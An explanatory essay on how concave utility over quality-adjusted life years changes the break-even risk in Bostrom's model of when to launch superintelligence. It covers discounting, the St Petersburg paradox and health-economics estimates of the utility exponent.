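# Concave utility over quality-adjusted life years: weighing catastrophe against delay

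## Life years, utility and the choice between acting now and waiting

Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. A utility function over QALYs describes how much a person values different totals. The function is concave if each additional QALY adds less value than the one before. Concavity matters most when a choice offers a very long life at the risk of immediate death, as some operations do. The faster the value of extra years falls, the smaller the risk of death worth taking for them.

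The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), applied this reasoning to a choice that would affect everyone at once. Superintelligence is artificial intelligence far more capable than human beings. Launching it might kill everyone, but it might also end ageing, and people who die before the launch would miss that benefit. Whether to launch early or wait depends partly on how much 1,400 years of life are worth to someone who can otherwise expect 40.

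### Valuing a longer life

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are calculated by multiplying each year of life by a weight for its quality. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 equal 7 QALYs, the same as seven years in full health. A weight of 0 means a state no better than being dead. The maximum weight is normally 1, for full health, but Bostrom lets a year after a successful launch count for two or even ten times as much as a year today, because he thinks life could become much better as well as longer.

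The usual way to rank risky options is by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone with 40 years left can flip a coin. Heads doubles her remaining life to 80 years and tails kills her immediately. She has 40 years left on average whether or not she flips, so she should be indifferent if she values every year equally. Bostrom thinks that few people would accept this bet, and that they might refuse it even if heads also came with $10,000 or an extra year of life. He offers no survey to support this, but it seems plausible.

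A concave utility function explains the refusal. If utility is u(x) = √x, where x is the number of years, then forty years have a utility of 6.32 and eighty years 8.94, well short of double. The coin flip has an expected utility of half of 8.94, or 4.47, which is also the utility of 20 years for certain. Those 20 years are the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount she would find equally good. Flipping the coin would in effect be as bad for her as losing half her remaining life. With the same function, ten more years add 0.85 to the utility of a 30-year life and only 0.13 to that of a 1,390-year life.

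Economists measure how sharply such a function bends by its absolute or relative risk aversion. Absolute risk aversion is −u″(x)/u′(x), where u′ is the slope of the function and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Relative risk aversion is that quantity multiplied by x. For the square root, relative risk aversion is 0.5 at every length of life, while absolute risk aversion is 1/(2x), which shrinks as life gets longer. A person with this utility function and 40 years left would give up nearly eight months to avoid a fair coin flip between gaining and losing ten years, but would give up only about nine days if they had 1,000 years left.

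Exponential utility, u(x) = (1 − e^(−κx))/κ, instead has constant absolute risk aversion, equal to κ. If κ is 0.01, the person would give up half a year to avoid the same flip, whether she has 40 years left or 1,000. Her relative risk aversion, however, is 0.4 at 40 years and 10 at 1,000. Two utility functions can therefore be similar over an ordinary lifespan but differ widely over centuries.

The square root is the power utility u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ) with γ = 0.5, apart from a constant factor that does not affect which option is preferred. It makes the arithmetic easy, but it is more concave than the function Bostrom uses as his main case, which has γ = 0.26.

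### Death rates and discounting

People don't know in advance how long they will live, so a model of life extension also needs a mortality hazard, the yearly rate of death. If the hazard is a constant m, life expectancy is 1/m. A hazard of 0.025 gives 40 years, and a hazard of 0.0007 gives about 1,400. With the lower hazard, lifespans would vary widely around the average. About 7 percent of people would die within the first century, from accidents for example, and about 3 percent would live past 5,000 years.

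Real hazards rise with age, so a constant hazard that gets the average length of life right places far too many of the deaths early. A constant hazard of 0.025 applied to some eight billion people implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, whereas Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year.

A discount rate ρ gives later years less weight only because they come later. At 3 percent, a year of life 30 years from now counts for about 0.41 of a year today. The discount rate excludes the chance of dying in the meantime, which the hazard already covers. With a constant hazard m, discounted life expectancy is 1/(m + ρ). At 3 percent, the 40 years shrink to 18.2 and the 1,400 years to 32.6, so a life 35 times as long is worth less than twice as much.

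Discounting and concave utility both reduce the value assigned to a very long life, and they are easily confused. Discounting values a year according to when it comes, whereas under concave utility the value of an extra year depends on how many years the person has in total. A year adds little if the person already has a thousand others.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette made by critics of the race to build superintelligence, because a person who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, and nobody now alive is safe in that sense. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of a fatal heart attack. The operation might kill her, but if it succeeds, she gains many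 years in better health. She could also postpone it in the hope of a more skilful surgeon, but she might die while waiting.

The analogy shows the two harms that any choice of launch date has to balance. A catastrophe at launch, which has some probability p, would take everything from everyone. Delay causes harm gradually, because ordinary deaths continue and the survivors receive the benefits later. But delay can also lower p if safety research progresses in the meantime.

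Suppose that p is 20 percent today and that a year of research cuts it by a tenth, to 18 percent. Waiting a year then raises the chance of a successful launch from 80 to 82 percent. But with a hazard of 0.025, each person has only a 97.5 percent chance of surviving the year. Since 97.5 percent of 82 percent is almost exactly 80 percent, each person's chance of living to see a successful launch is nearly the same either way.

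Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where Jan Kulveit, who works on AI alignment, objected to the surgery analogy. He pointed out that a patient decides about her own operation, whereas the paper's calculation resembles a social planner deciding for her. The calculation also leaves out much that people want besides QALYs, such as a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that one can work out the trade-offs to inform a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it does not supply the patient's consent, which is a good part of what makes risky surgery acceptable.

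### The linear go/no-go model

Bostrom starts with the crudest version of the choice, between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without superintelligence, he takes average remaining life expectancy to be 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, he assumes that medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, between 0.05 and 0.08 percent a year. This death rate yields his life expectancy of 1,400 years. He calls the figure conservative because superintelligence might also reduce accidents and infectious disease, but it is conservative only if ageing can be treated at all.

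If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. With quality weights q0 before the launch and q1 after it, and hazards m0 and m1, the condition becomes

x < 1 − (q0 · m1)/(q1 · m0).

The cut-off depends only on the ratio between the life at risk and the life a successful launch would provide. Bostrom also calculates the cut-off for a much smaller gain, in which a successful launch adds only 20 years.

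| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

So the famous figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. Replacing the 40 years with 50 still leaves the cut-off above 96 percent. Discounting at 3 percent a year, with no change in quality, reduces the 1,400 years to 32.6 and the 40 years to 18.2, which lowers the cut-off to about 44 percent. Concave utility also lowers it, because it shrinks the ratio between the values of the two lives.

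Under the linear model, launching is still the better option at a risk of 97 percent, just below the limit. Launching then carries a 97 percent chance that everyone dies today and a 3 percent chance of a life that lasts 1,400 years on average. The overall average is 42 years, against 40 for never launching, and a person with linear utility cares only about that average. Anyone who would refuse the coin flip has reason to refuse this gamble as well.

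Bostrom's figure of 97 percent is a break-even point between two options that do not include launching later, not a risk he says humanity should accept. Once he allows for waiting, a starting risk of 80 percent, well under the cut-off, calls for a delay of nearly 14 years if the risk falls by a tenth each year, even with linear utility and no discounting. He also writes that his analysis implies no particular policy, but he heads his table of cut-offs "Acceptable AI-risk", which makes them easy to misread as recommendations. In Brazil, Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026) said that on the model's logic a launch would be justifiable even if it destroyed humanity in 96 cases out of 100, but added that the paper does not recommend launching immediately.

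The model uses the probability that everyone dies, which is narrower than the probability of building a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Bostrom notes that some or all people might survive a misaligned system, in which case the tolerable chance of misalignment is even higher. One commenter beneath *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that a launch might instead leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude, an outcome worse than death. That possibility would lower the tolerable chance, but the model excludes it because its worst outcome is zero further years.

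### Whose lives enter the sum

Everything so far concerns people who are already alive. Bostrom calls this the person-affecting perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one, which also counts people whose existence depends on what we do now. If everyone alive today lived out a comfortable life and left no descendants, that would be an immense loss on the impersonal view, but on the person-affecting view it would be a loss only to the extent that it made existing people's lives worse.

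Bostrom chose the person-affecting view for *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and left the impersonal analysis for later work. In the discussion beneath the paper, he wrote of this view, "I would not argue that this is the correct stance", and suggested that it might be one component of a more complex position. Several commenters thought even that was too generous to a view that gives the survival of humanity no weight of its own.

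His earlier paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) shows how much this matters. In it he counted all possible future people, each at full value. On a conservative estimate, the stars of our supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ human beings, and every second of delay in settling them forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. Even so, the chance of settling them at all matters far more than the date, because galaxies last for billions of years and the delays that anyone can influence last for years or decades. He concluded that lowering existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

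Both calculations are linear, so neither gives less weight to an additional year or life when there are already many. Yet the 2026 model rates launching with a 97 percent chance of extinction as equal to never launching, while the 2003 argument would justify waiting for a geological span of time to reduce the risk by one percentage point. Making individuals' utility concave in their own life years could not turn the first result into the second, because everyone now alive would be dead long before such a wait ended.

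Bostrom's 2003 paper briefly discusses a utilitarian who cares only about existing people. He wrote that she has to balance speed against safety, and that the case for speed could be extremely strong if some people now alive might live to enjoy vastly longer lives. The strength of that case depends on whether the marginal utility of extra healthy years falls steeply beyond some point, and Bostrom thought it by no means clear that it must.

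## Why a concave function gives less weight to very large gains

The choice between launching now and never launching is the simplest place to see how far diminishing returns to life years change a decision. Write L0 for the years a person can expect without superintelligence, L1 for the years after a successful launch, and p for the risk that the launch kills everyone. Never launching has a utility of u(L0). Launching now has an expected utility of (1 − p) · u(L1) + p · u(0), where u(0) is the utility of dying immediately. The two options are equally good at the break-even risk

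p* = (u(L1) − u(L0)) / (u(L1) − u(0)).

If dying immediately has a utility of zero, this simplifies to

p* = 1 − u(L0)/u(L1).

For the power function u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), the constant 1/(1−γ) cancels. With α = 1 − γ, what remains is

p* = 1 − (L0/L1)^α.

When γ is 0, this is the linear cut-off of 97 percent for a life of 1,400 years. When γ lies between 0 and 1, the exponent α is below 1, which moves the fraction L0/L1 closer to 1 and lowers the break-even risk. (At a γ of 1 or more, immediate death has a utility of minus infinity, and the power function rejects any risk of it.)

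The table gives the break-even risk for someone with 40 years left.

| γ | 60 years | 1,400 years | 14,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 97.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.15 | 29.2% | 95.1% | 99.3% |
| 0.26 | 25.9% | 92.8% | 98.7% |
| 0.35 | 23.2% | 90.1% | 97.8% |
| 0.5 | 18.4% | 83.1% | 94.7% |
| 0.8 | 7.8% | 50.9% | 69.0% |

Bostrom uses 0.15, 0.26 and 0.35 as his low, medium and high values, which he derives from estimates in health economics. The values 0.5 and 0.8 are above his range. Because the function applies to QALYs, the last column also covers a life of 1,400 years in which each year is ten times as good as a year today.

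The formula treats both lengths of life as certain, although they are averages. With a constant death rate, the expected utility of a life is lower than the utility of its average length, by about 8 percent when γ is 0.26. This percentage is the same for long and short lives, so it cancels out and the figures in the table don't change. If the 40 years were certain and only the 1,400 were an average, the break-even risk would be 92.1 percent instead of 92.8.

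### Why the tolerable risk falls so little

At γ = 0.26, a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. Concavity therefore cuts the longer life's relative value by three-fifths, but it lowers the break-even risk p* by little more than four percentage points, because p* is one minus the inverse of the ratio. The inverse rises from 2.9 percent (1/35) to about 7 percent (1/14), so p* falls from about 97 percent to about 93 percent.

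The change looks larger when expressed as the minimum chance of success needed to justify a launch, which rises two and a half times, from 1 in 35 to 1 in 14. If the only alternative is never to launch, this changes the decision for someone who thinks catastrophe is 95 percent likely. Someone who puts the risk at 20 or 50 percent would still launch under every value of γ in the table.

The same curvature has a larger proportional effect when the gain is modest. If a successful launch adds 20 years, moving γ from 0 to 0.26 cuts the break-even risk from 33.3 to 25.9 percent, a reduction of more than a fifth. For the 1,400-year life, the reduction is less than a twentieth. Someone who puts the risk at 30 percent and expects 60 years of life after a success would launch under linear utility but not at γ = 0.26. In percentage points, a slight curvature lowers the break-even risk most when the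 new life is about 2.7 times as long as the old one. Here that is 109 years, and γ = 0.26 lowers the break-even risk from 63 to 52 percent.

Bostrom's own prize is close to this range once he discounts it. His main model with concave utility applies the power function to QALYs discounted at 3 percent, and assumes that life after launch is twice as good as life today. A successful launch is then worth 65.1 discounted QALYs and never launching is worth 18.2, so the prize is 3.6 times the value of never launching instead of 35 times. The break-even risk is 72 percent under linear utility and 61 percent at γ = 0.26. Curvature therefore matters in his model, but largely because discounting has already shrunk the prize.

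A person's refusal of a coin flip that would either double her remaining life or kill her is weak evidence about how she would treat much larger prizes. She would refuse it with any γ above 0, and she would refuse it even with Bostrom's bonus of one extra year if her γ were above about 0.018. Someone with a γ of 0.02 would refuse both versions but still accept a risk of death of up to 96.9 percent for a life of 1,400 years. At γ = 0.26, a life has to be about 2.55 times as long to have twice the utility, so she would take the flip if heads brought her 102 years instead of 80.

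Bostrom mentions critics who think it would be wildly irresponsible to expose humanity to even a 1 in 10 chance of annihilation. To defend that view with a power utility function, they would have to assume a γ above 0.97, because only then would a person refuse a 10 percent risk of death for a life of 1,400 years. But at that value, she would prefer a fifth of a second of life for certain to an even chance of 80 more years or immediate death, and nobody is that cautious. The critics therefore need a function with a different shape, or a reason unrelated to how people value their own extra years, such as the loss of future generations.

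### Why a long enough life justifies almost any risk

However slowly it rises, a power function with γ below 1 never levels off. Turning the break-even formula around gives the length of life that would make up for a given risk:

L1 = L0 / (1 − p)^(1/α).

Greater curvature increases the gain needed to justify a risk, but some finite gain is always enough. Justifying a 99.9 percent risk of immediate death takes 40,000 years under linear utility, about 453,000 years at γ = 0.26, and 40 million years at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.8 it takes 40 million billion years, far longer than the universe has existed. Each time the chance of success falls to a tenth of what it was, the gain must grow tenfold under linear utility and about 22-fold at γ = 0.26.

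Extremely long lives can affect the result even if they are very unlikely. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years leaves out more radical possibilities, such as uploading a mind to a computer and keeping backup copies, which could make lives vastly longer. Suppose that a successful launch has a 1 percent chance of giving people ten million years and otherwise gives them 1,400. At γ = 0.26, that 1 percent chance accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the expected utility of success and raises the break-even risk from 92.8 to 99.1 percent. A guess about a remote possibility then changes the break-even risk more than the choice between Bostrom's low and high values of γ does.

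### The St Petersburg gamble

Mathematicians met the same difficulty with money three centuries ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces it to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who described a gamble with a die in 1713. Gabriel Cramér simplified it in 1728. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. She wins one coin if that happens on the first toss, and the prize doubles with each further toss. Each possible result adds half a coin to the expected value (½ · 1, ¼ · 2, ⅛ · 4, ...), so the total is infinite. A player who maximised her expected winnings would pay any sum to take part, although she would have a three-in-four chance of winning no more than two coins.

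Cramér offered two solutions. The first was that more money makes no difference beyond some point, because a sensible person would enjoy twenty million coins no more than ten million. If every prize above about 17 million coins counts as 17 million, the game is worth only 13 coins. The second was that the value of money rises with its square root (γ = 0.5). This gives the game an expected utility of 1.71, equal to that of a certain payment of 2.9 coins. At γ = 0.26, the game is worth about 4.5 coins. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, independently proposed a similar solution using the logarithm in 1738.

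The square root and the logarithm resolve the original game only because its prizes grow too slowly to make the expected utility infinite. The mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring the paradox back. For a player with square-root utility, prizes of 1, 4, 16 and 64 coins have utilities of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the expected utility is infinite again. At γ = 0.26, the prizes need only grow by a factor of 2.55 with each toss, the same factor that made the coin flip acceptable. With logarithmic utility, the prizes must grow faster. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses prizes of $100, $10,000, $100 million and so on, each the square of the one before, and by the tenth toss the prize is a one followed by 1,024 zeros. Cramér's first solution still works because it limits the value of any prize, whatever its size.

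The gamble works equally well with years of life as prizes. The problem does not depend on infinitely many prizes, so it remains even if we accept the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's objection that anyone who offers the game must be lying, since no bank has unlimited funds. One could say the same of an offer of unlimited years. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying woman who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years with a 0.999 probability of working, then for one worth 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades she holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21, and she dies that night.

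With a power function, each trade multiplies her expected utility by 10^α · 0.999. At γ = 0.26 this factor is about 5.5, so she accepts every trade, and she would still do so at γ = 0.99. A logarithmic function would stop her after about a thousand trades, but only because the devil raises the prize by just a factor of ten each time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a steeper series of trades in *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009), building on an argument by Wei Dai. It starts with an 80 percent chance of living 10^(10^10) years. Each trade lowers the chance of survival by one part in a million and replaces a lifespan of x years with one of 10^x years. Even the logarithm of the lifespan grows enormously at every step, so someone with logarithmic utility also keeps trading until her chance of survival is one in 10^1,000. To avoid ending up there, she would have to refuse some particular trade, even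 though each one looks favorable. Yudkowsky admitted that the dilemma confused him.

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, it ranks that probability of some large enough finite benefit above the sure one. They show that under expected utility theory this is equivalent to utility having no upper limit. A theory that avoids recklessness must either violate transitivity (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C) or be what they call timid. Under a timid theory, a tiny increase in risk is sometimes not worth taking, however much larger the prize becomes. They find timidity hard to accept too, and doubt that the value of additional happy years has an upper limit.

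The economist Kenneth Arrow drew the opposite conclusion from the St Petersburg game, that a rational person's utility must have an upper limit. A good argument for this uses continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. It requires that if B lies between A and C in value, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. But if C is a gamble with infinite expected utility, any chance of C, however small, makes the mixture better than B. Utility can remain unlimited if the axiom isn't applied to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, but that doesn't solve the problem of the devil's tickets, which involve only finite prizes and a finite number of trades.

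Bostrom's main model also limits the value of a longer life by discounting future years. At 3 percent a year, an endless life at today's quality is worth only 33.3 discounted years, so at γ = 0.26 lengthening life alone could not justify a risk above 36 percent. The model does not limit quality, so if each year after a launch could be a thousand or a million times as good as a year today, the break-even risk would again approach 100 percent.

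## How curved people's preferences over length of life are

Bostrom's main value of γ, 0.26, comes from health economics, where researchers have asked patients, students and members of the public to choose between shorter and longer lives. Most were moderately risk-averse about length of life. The choices involved only lives of ordinary human length, so the answers are better evidence about an extra decade than about an extra thousand years.

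### What the standard QALY model assumes

In the standard model, t years in health state q have a utility of V(q) · t, where V(q) is the quality weight. A person who fits the model is therefore risk-neutral over length of life, so they consider an even chance of ten years or immediate death as good as five years for certain.

*Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality* (Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson, 1997) showed that, under expected utility, the QALY model requires little more than risk neutrality over length of life. If someone is risk-neutral in every state of health, plotting her utility against years of life gives a straight line for each state. The lines all start from the same point because zero years in pain are no different from zero years in good health, which Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues (1998) call the zero-condition. The lines can therefore differ only in slope, and their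 slopes are the quality weights.

Health economists use the linear version largely because, once they have a weight for each health state, they can add up years without measuring how each patient values length of life. The power version replaces t with t^α, where α = 1 − γ. Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980) developed it in *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status* with coronary artery disease and chronic kidney disease in mind, since patients with either may have to trade length of life against quality.

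The power version requires that a person's attitude to gambles over years of life doesn't depend on her health during those years (utility independence). It also requires that she be willing to give up the same fraction of her life for better health, however long that life is. For example, if she would accept 8 healthy years in place of 10 with back pain, she must also accept 32 in place of 40. Pliskin and his co-authors found that people's stated preferences were consistent with this form.

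These conditions imply that people's preferences between gambles stay the same when every length of life is multiplied by the same number. If 4 years for certain are as good to someone as a coin flip between 10 years and death, then 40 years are as good as a coin flip between 100 years and death, and 400 are as good as one between 1,000 years and death. This lets Bostrom apply a number measured over decades to centuries.

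Attema and Brouwer (2010) noted in *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO* that the evidence for constant proportional trade-offs is mixed. In an online survey reported in *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, 5,367 people each made 30 to 40 choices between a longer life with health problems and a shorter one without. Their answers, which covered 27 lifespans, ruled out a value strictly proportional to length of life and gave some support to a power function, which fitted better.

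### Asking patients to gamble

McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker interviewed patients with operable lung cancer for *Fallacy of the Five-Year Survival in Lung Cancer* (1978). Surgery could offer these patients a better chance of surviving five years than radiotherapy, but the operation might kill them. The patients were strongly averse to any risk of immediate death. When the researchers combined these attitudes with the survival statistics, radiotherapy appeared to be the better treatment for several of the patients.

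To turn such an attitude into a number, a researcher can ask for the certainty equivalent of a gamble over years of life. Stiggelbout, Kiebert and colleagues (1994), in *Utility Assessment in Cancer Patients*, put questions of this kind to 30 men who were free of disease after testicular cancer, and 85 percent of them were risk-averse. According to Bleichrodt and Pinto, in *The Validity of QALYs Under Non-Expected Utility* (2005), the median patient was indifferent between 4 years in good health and an even chance of 10 years or death. Under expected utility with a power function, that answer means

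4^α = ½ · 10^α,

so α is ln 0.5 / ln 0.4, or 0.76. This corresponds to a γ of 0.24, very close to Bostrom's main value.

Miyamoto and Eraker (1985), in *Parameter Estimates for a QALY Utility Model*, had already fitted the power function to choices in which 46 patients with coronary artery disease compared survival with and without angina. They interpreted the exponent as each patient's attitude to risk, and discussed the estimates in connection with bypass surgery, which Bostrom also uses as his analogy. They acknowledged preliminary evidence that people do not satisfy the model's assumptions, but thought the model worth using because it was simple.

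Several attitudes can produce the same certainty equivalent. Many people don't treat a probability of one half as one half. If the median cancer patient gave it a weight of only 0.4, he would value the gamble at 0.4 · 10 = 4 years even with linear utility, so we couldn't infer from his answer that later years are worth less to him.

He might also dread immediate death for its own sake. *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* raises the possibility that people would appear less risk-averse if the bad outcome were death in a week instead of immediate death. McNeil and her colleagues later used death within a few months as the bad outcome.

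The difference matters a good deal for long lives. Suppose that immediate death is as bad for the median patient as losing two years on top of all his remaining ones, and that his utility is otherwise linear. An even chance of 10 years or immediate death is then worth ½ · 10 − ½ · 2 = 4 years, which is the answer he gave. With 40 years left, he would refuse a coin flip between 81 years and immediate death. Yet he would accept up to a 97.0 percent risk of death for a chance at 1,400 years, compared with 93.2 percent if a power function explained the same answer. His dread of immediate death makes him cautious when the possible gain is small but nearly risk-neutral when it is large.

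### Cancelling out the probabilities

Bleichrodt and Pinto used the trade-off method, which gives the same result however a person weights probabilities. They asked 51 economics students in Barcelona to imagine having symptoms that were equally likely to come from disease A or disease B. Treatment had to begin before anyone knew which disease it was. One treatment gave 55 years in good health if the disease was A and no further life if it was B. The other gave 45 years under A and t₁ years under B. Each student named the value of t₁ that made the two treatments equally good.

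In the next question, the first treatment gave 55 years under A and t₁ years under B, while the second gave 45 years under A and t₂ years under B, with the student now naming t₂. In both questions, a gain under B makes up for a ten-year loss under A, so the step from zero to t₁ must be worth as much to her as the step from t₁ to t₂. Her weights for the two diseases cancel out because they are the same in both questions.

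Repeating the question six times gives six steps of equal utility. If utility were linear, the steps would also be equal in length. The median answers were 2.3, 5.1, 8.2, 12.3, 17.3 and 22.6 years, so the steps grew from 2.3 years to 5.3. The first 8.2 years gave half the utility of all 22.6. After excluding two students, Bleichrodt and Pinto classed 59 percent of the remaining students as having concave utility, 27 percent as having linear utility and 2 percent as having convex utility. The rest followed no clear pattern.

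In a second experiment, 32 other students considered life with back pain and with migraine instead of life in good health. They made a series of choices rather than naming a figure, and most again had concave utility (75 percent for back pain and 78 percent for migraine). After correcting for the number of tests, Bleichrodt and Pinto found no significant difference between the curves for the three health states, which supports utility independence.

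These experiments are the best evidence that the curvature is real and not merely a distortion of probabilities. But under prospect theory, which gives losses more weight than gains, the correction works only if a student saw all the lifespans as gains or all as losses. A twenty-year-old who expects to live another 60 years may well see 12 years as a loss.

### Giving up years for health

Economists can also measure curvature without asking anyone to gamble. In a time trade-off, a person says how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a poorer state. If she says eight, the linear model gives the poorer state a weight of 0.8. But if later years are worth less to her, she is giving up the two years she values least, and 0.8 is too low. With an exponent of 0.74, the correct weight is 0.8^0.74, or about 0.85. When Stiggelbout and colleagues made a similar correction, time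 trade-off scores rose, and for three of the health profiles they no longer differed significantly from scores based on gambles.

Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues estimated the exponent from a much larger sample in *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*. They first asked 977 members of the Spanish public to make ten-year trade-offs for 43 health states. They then asked 300 others to compare two versions of the coming year, each followed by nine years in full health. One version was a whole year in a particular state. The other was some months in full health and the rest of the year in the worst state on the list. These respondents named the number of healthy months that made the two versions equally good.

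If a QALY model is right, the answers to the first survey should predict the answers to the second. The linear model's predictions were significantly wrong for 34 of the 41 states tested, compared with 31 for the best exponential function and nine for the best power function.

| Study | Participants | Method | Length of life in the questions | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiggelbout and colleagues | 30 former cancer patients | Certainty equivalent | 10 years in the question described above | 0.76, from the median answer |
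| Bleichrodt and Pinto, good health | 51 students | Trade-off method | Up to 55 years | 0.74 |
| Bleichrodt and Pinto, back pain | 32 students | Trade-off method | Up to 55 years | 0.81 |
| Bleichrodt and Pinto, migraine | 32 students | Trade-off method | Up to 55 years | 0.75 |
| Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues | 977 and 300 members of the public | Time trade-off | 10 years | 0.65 |

The exponents for the students are means of the individual estimates. The Spanish survey has the lowest exponent, 0.65, which means the most curvature. But its questions involved no risk, so, as Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues pointed out, the exponent can't measure risk aversion. It reflects some mixture of impatience and the falling value of extra years. They also listed as a limitation that the two versions of life differed only in the first year.

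### How Bostrom arrives at 0.26

Bostrom writes that estimates of the exponent typically lie between 0.65 and 0.85. Subtracting these from one gives his high and low values of γ, 0.35 and 0.15. His medium value of 0.26 corresponds to an exponent of 0.74, the mean among the Barcelona students for years in good health. He cites that experiment, and he also cites a 2006 article by the Spanish team for the claim that the power model predicts best.

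His range summarises the averages reasonably well, though it leans towards more curvature. The Spanish team reported that mean exponents in earlier work ranged from 0.74 to 1.03, where an exponent above 1 means later years are worth more than earlier ones. Individuals also differ more than his three values suggest. The standard deviation of the exponent among the students was 0.15, so a γ of 0.11 or 0.41 would not be unusual. The break-even risks at those two values are 96 and 88 percent for someone with 40 years left who is offered 1,400. If the power function is right, even large differences between people hardly affect the choice between launching now and never launching.

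A more serious problem is that Bostrom may have counted discounting twice. He applies his γ of 0.26 to years he has already discounted, but the students in Bleichrodt and Pinto's study valued undiscounted years. Bleichrodt and Pinto named both diminishing value and discounting as plausible reasons why later years counted for less, and their method can't separate the two. If the students gave later years less weight partly because they were further away, γ already includes some discounting.

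As a rough correction, we can discount the students' median answers at 3 percent and then fit a power function to the results. This gives an exponent of about 0.87, so γ is about 0.13, which is half of Bostrom's main value and slightly below his low one. In his main model, this lower γ would raise the break-even risk from 61 to 67 percent. Nobody measured the students' discount rate, so the 3 percent is an assumption, but some correction seems necessary when using a discount rate and γ together.

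### From decades to centuries

Someone with 40 years left and a γ of 0.26 would accept a coin flip between death and 102 years, which is a believable degree of caution, so she would also accept one between death and 1,400 years. She would refuse the second flip only if (40/1,400)^α were greater than ½, which requires α below ln 2 / ln 35, or 0.195, and therefore γ above 0.805.

Many people would probably refuse that coin flip, although none of the experiments described here included it. A power function can't easily describe their preferences, because it values a coin flip at the same fraction of the prize whatever the prize is. With a γ of 0.805, that fraction is one thirty-fifth, so a person would accept three and a half months in place of an even chance of ten years, whereas the median cancer patient wanted four years. Someone who agrees with that patient about ten years but still refuses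 the flip for 1,400 years has a utility function that flattens out faster than any power function that fits her first answer.

The experiments do not exclude such a function. Bleichrodt and Pinto also fitted an exponential function to each student's answers and found that it did no worse than the power function. With the median estimates for good health and a range of 22.6 years, the exponential function's absolute risk aversion κ is about 0.046 per year. Over that range, the two curves stay within about four points of each other on a scale of 0 to 100, but beyond it they give very different results. For someone with 40 years left who is offered 1,400, the break-even risk is 92 percent under the power function with the median exponent of 0.72, and 16 percent under the exponential function. The exponential function also implies refusing the coin flip however many years heads would bring.

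They also tried a third form, the expo-power function, because under it people become less averse to a fixed gamble as their lives get longer, but more averse to a gamble that grows in proportion to length of life. Economists generally consider this pattern realistic, and neither of the simpler functions has both features. The expo-power function fitted about as well as the other two. At the mean estimate, it has almost the same shape as the exponential, and the break-even risk is 17 percent.

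So the students' answers are compatible both with accepting a 92 percent risk of death for 1,400 years and with refusing a 20 percent risk for the same gain. The Spanish survey favours the power function, but its respondents were rearranging a single year within a ten-year period, which cannot show how utility behaves after a century. Bostrom includes an exponential function as a check, but he sets κ at only 0.004 to match γ = 0.26 at the size of his prize, so it doesn't test what happens if the students' exponential curve is right.

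Discounting makes the extrapolation less extreme. At 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years in Bostrom's main model come to 65.1 discounted QALYs and the students' 22.6 years come to 16.4, so he has to extend the curve about fourfold rather than sixtyfold. But half of the 65.1 comes from his assumption that life after a launch would be twice as good as life now, and nobody in these experiments was choosing between lives better than good health. The other half depends on people discounting the distant future at the same rate as the next few decades.

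### Whether seventy years are enough

Another reason some people would turn down 1,400 years is that they think a normal lifespan is enough. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. On this view, it is unfortunate to die before about seventy, but living much longer is not significantly better, just as there is no point in pouring more into a full cup. The utility curve rises until about seventy and is then nearly flat.

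The full cup view is related to the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, for which Bostrom cites John Harris's *The Value of Life* (1985) and a 1997 article by the health economist Alan Williams. According to that argument, which is about fairness between people, someone who dies young has missed out on a fair share of life, so people who have not yet had a normal lifespan should have priority for treatment. Bostrom observes that if it became normal to live to 500, a fair innings would presumably lengthen too. The full cup view is about how much further years are worth to the person who lives them, and on that view years after seventy aren't worth much, even if everyone else is living to 500.

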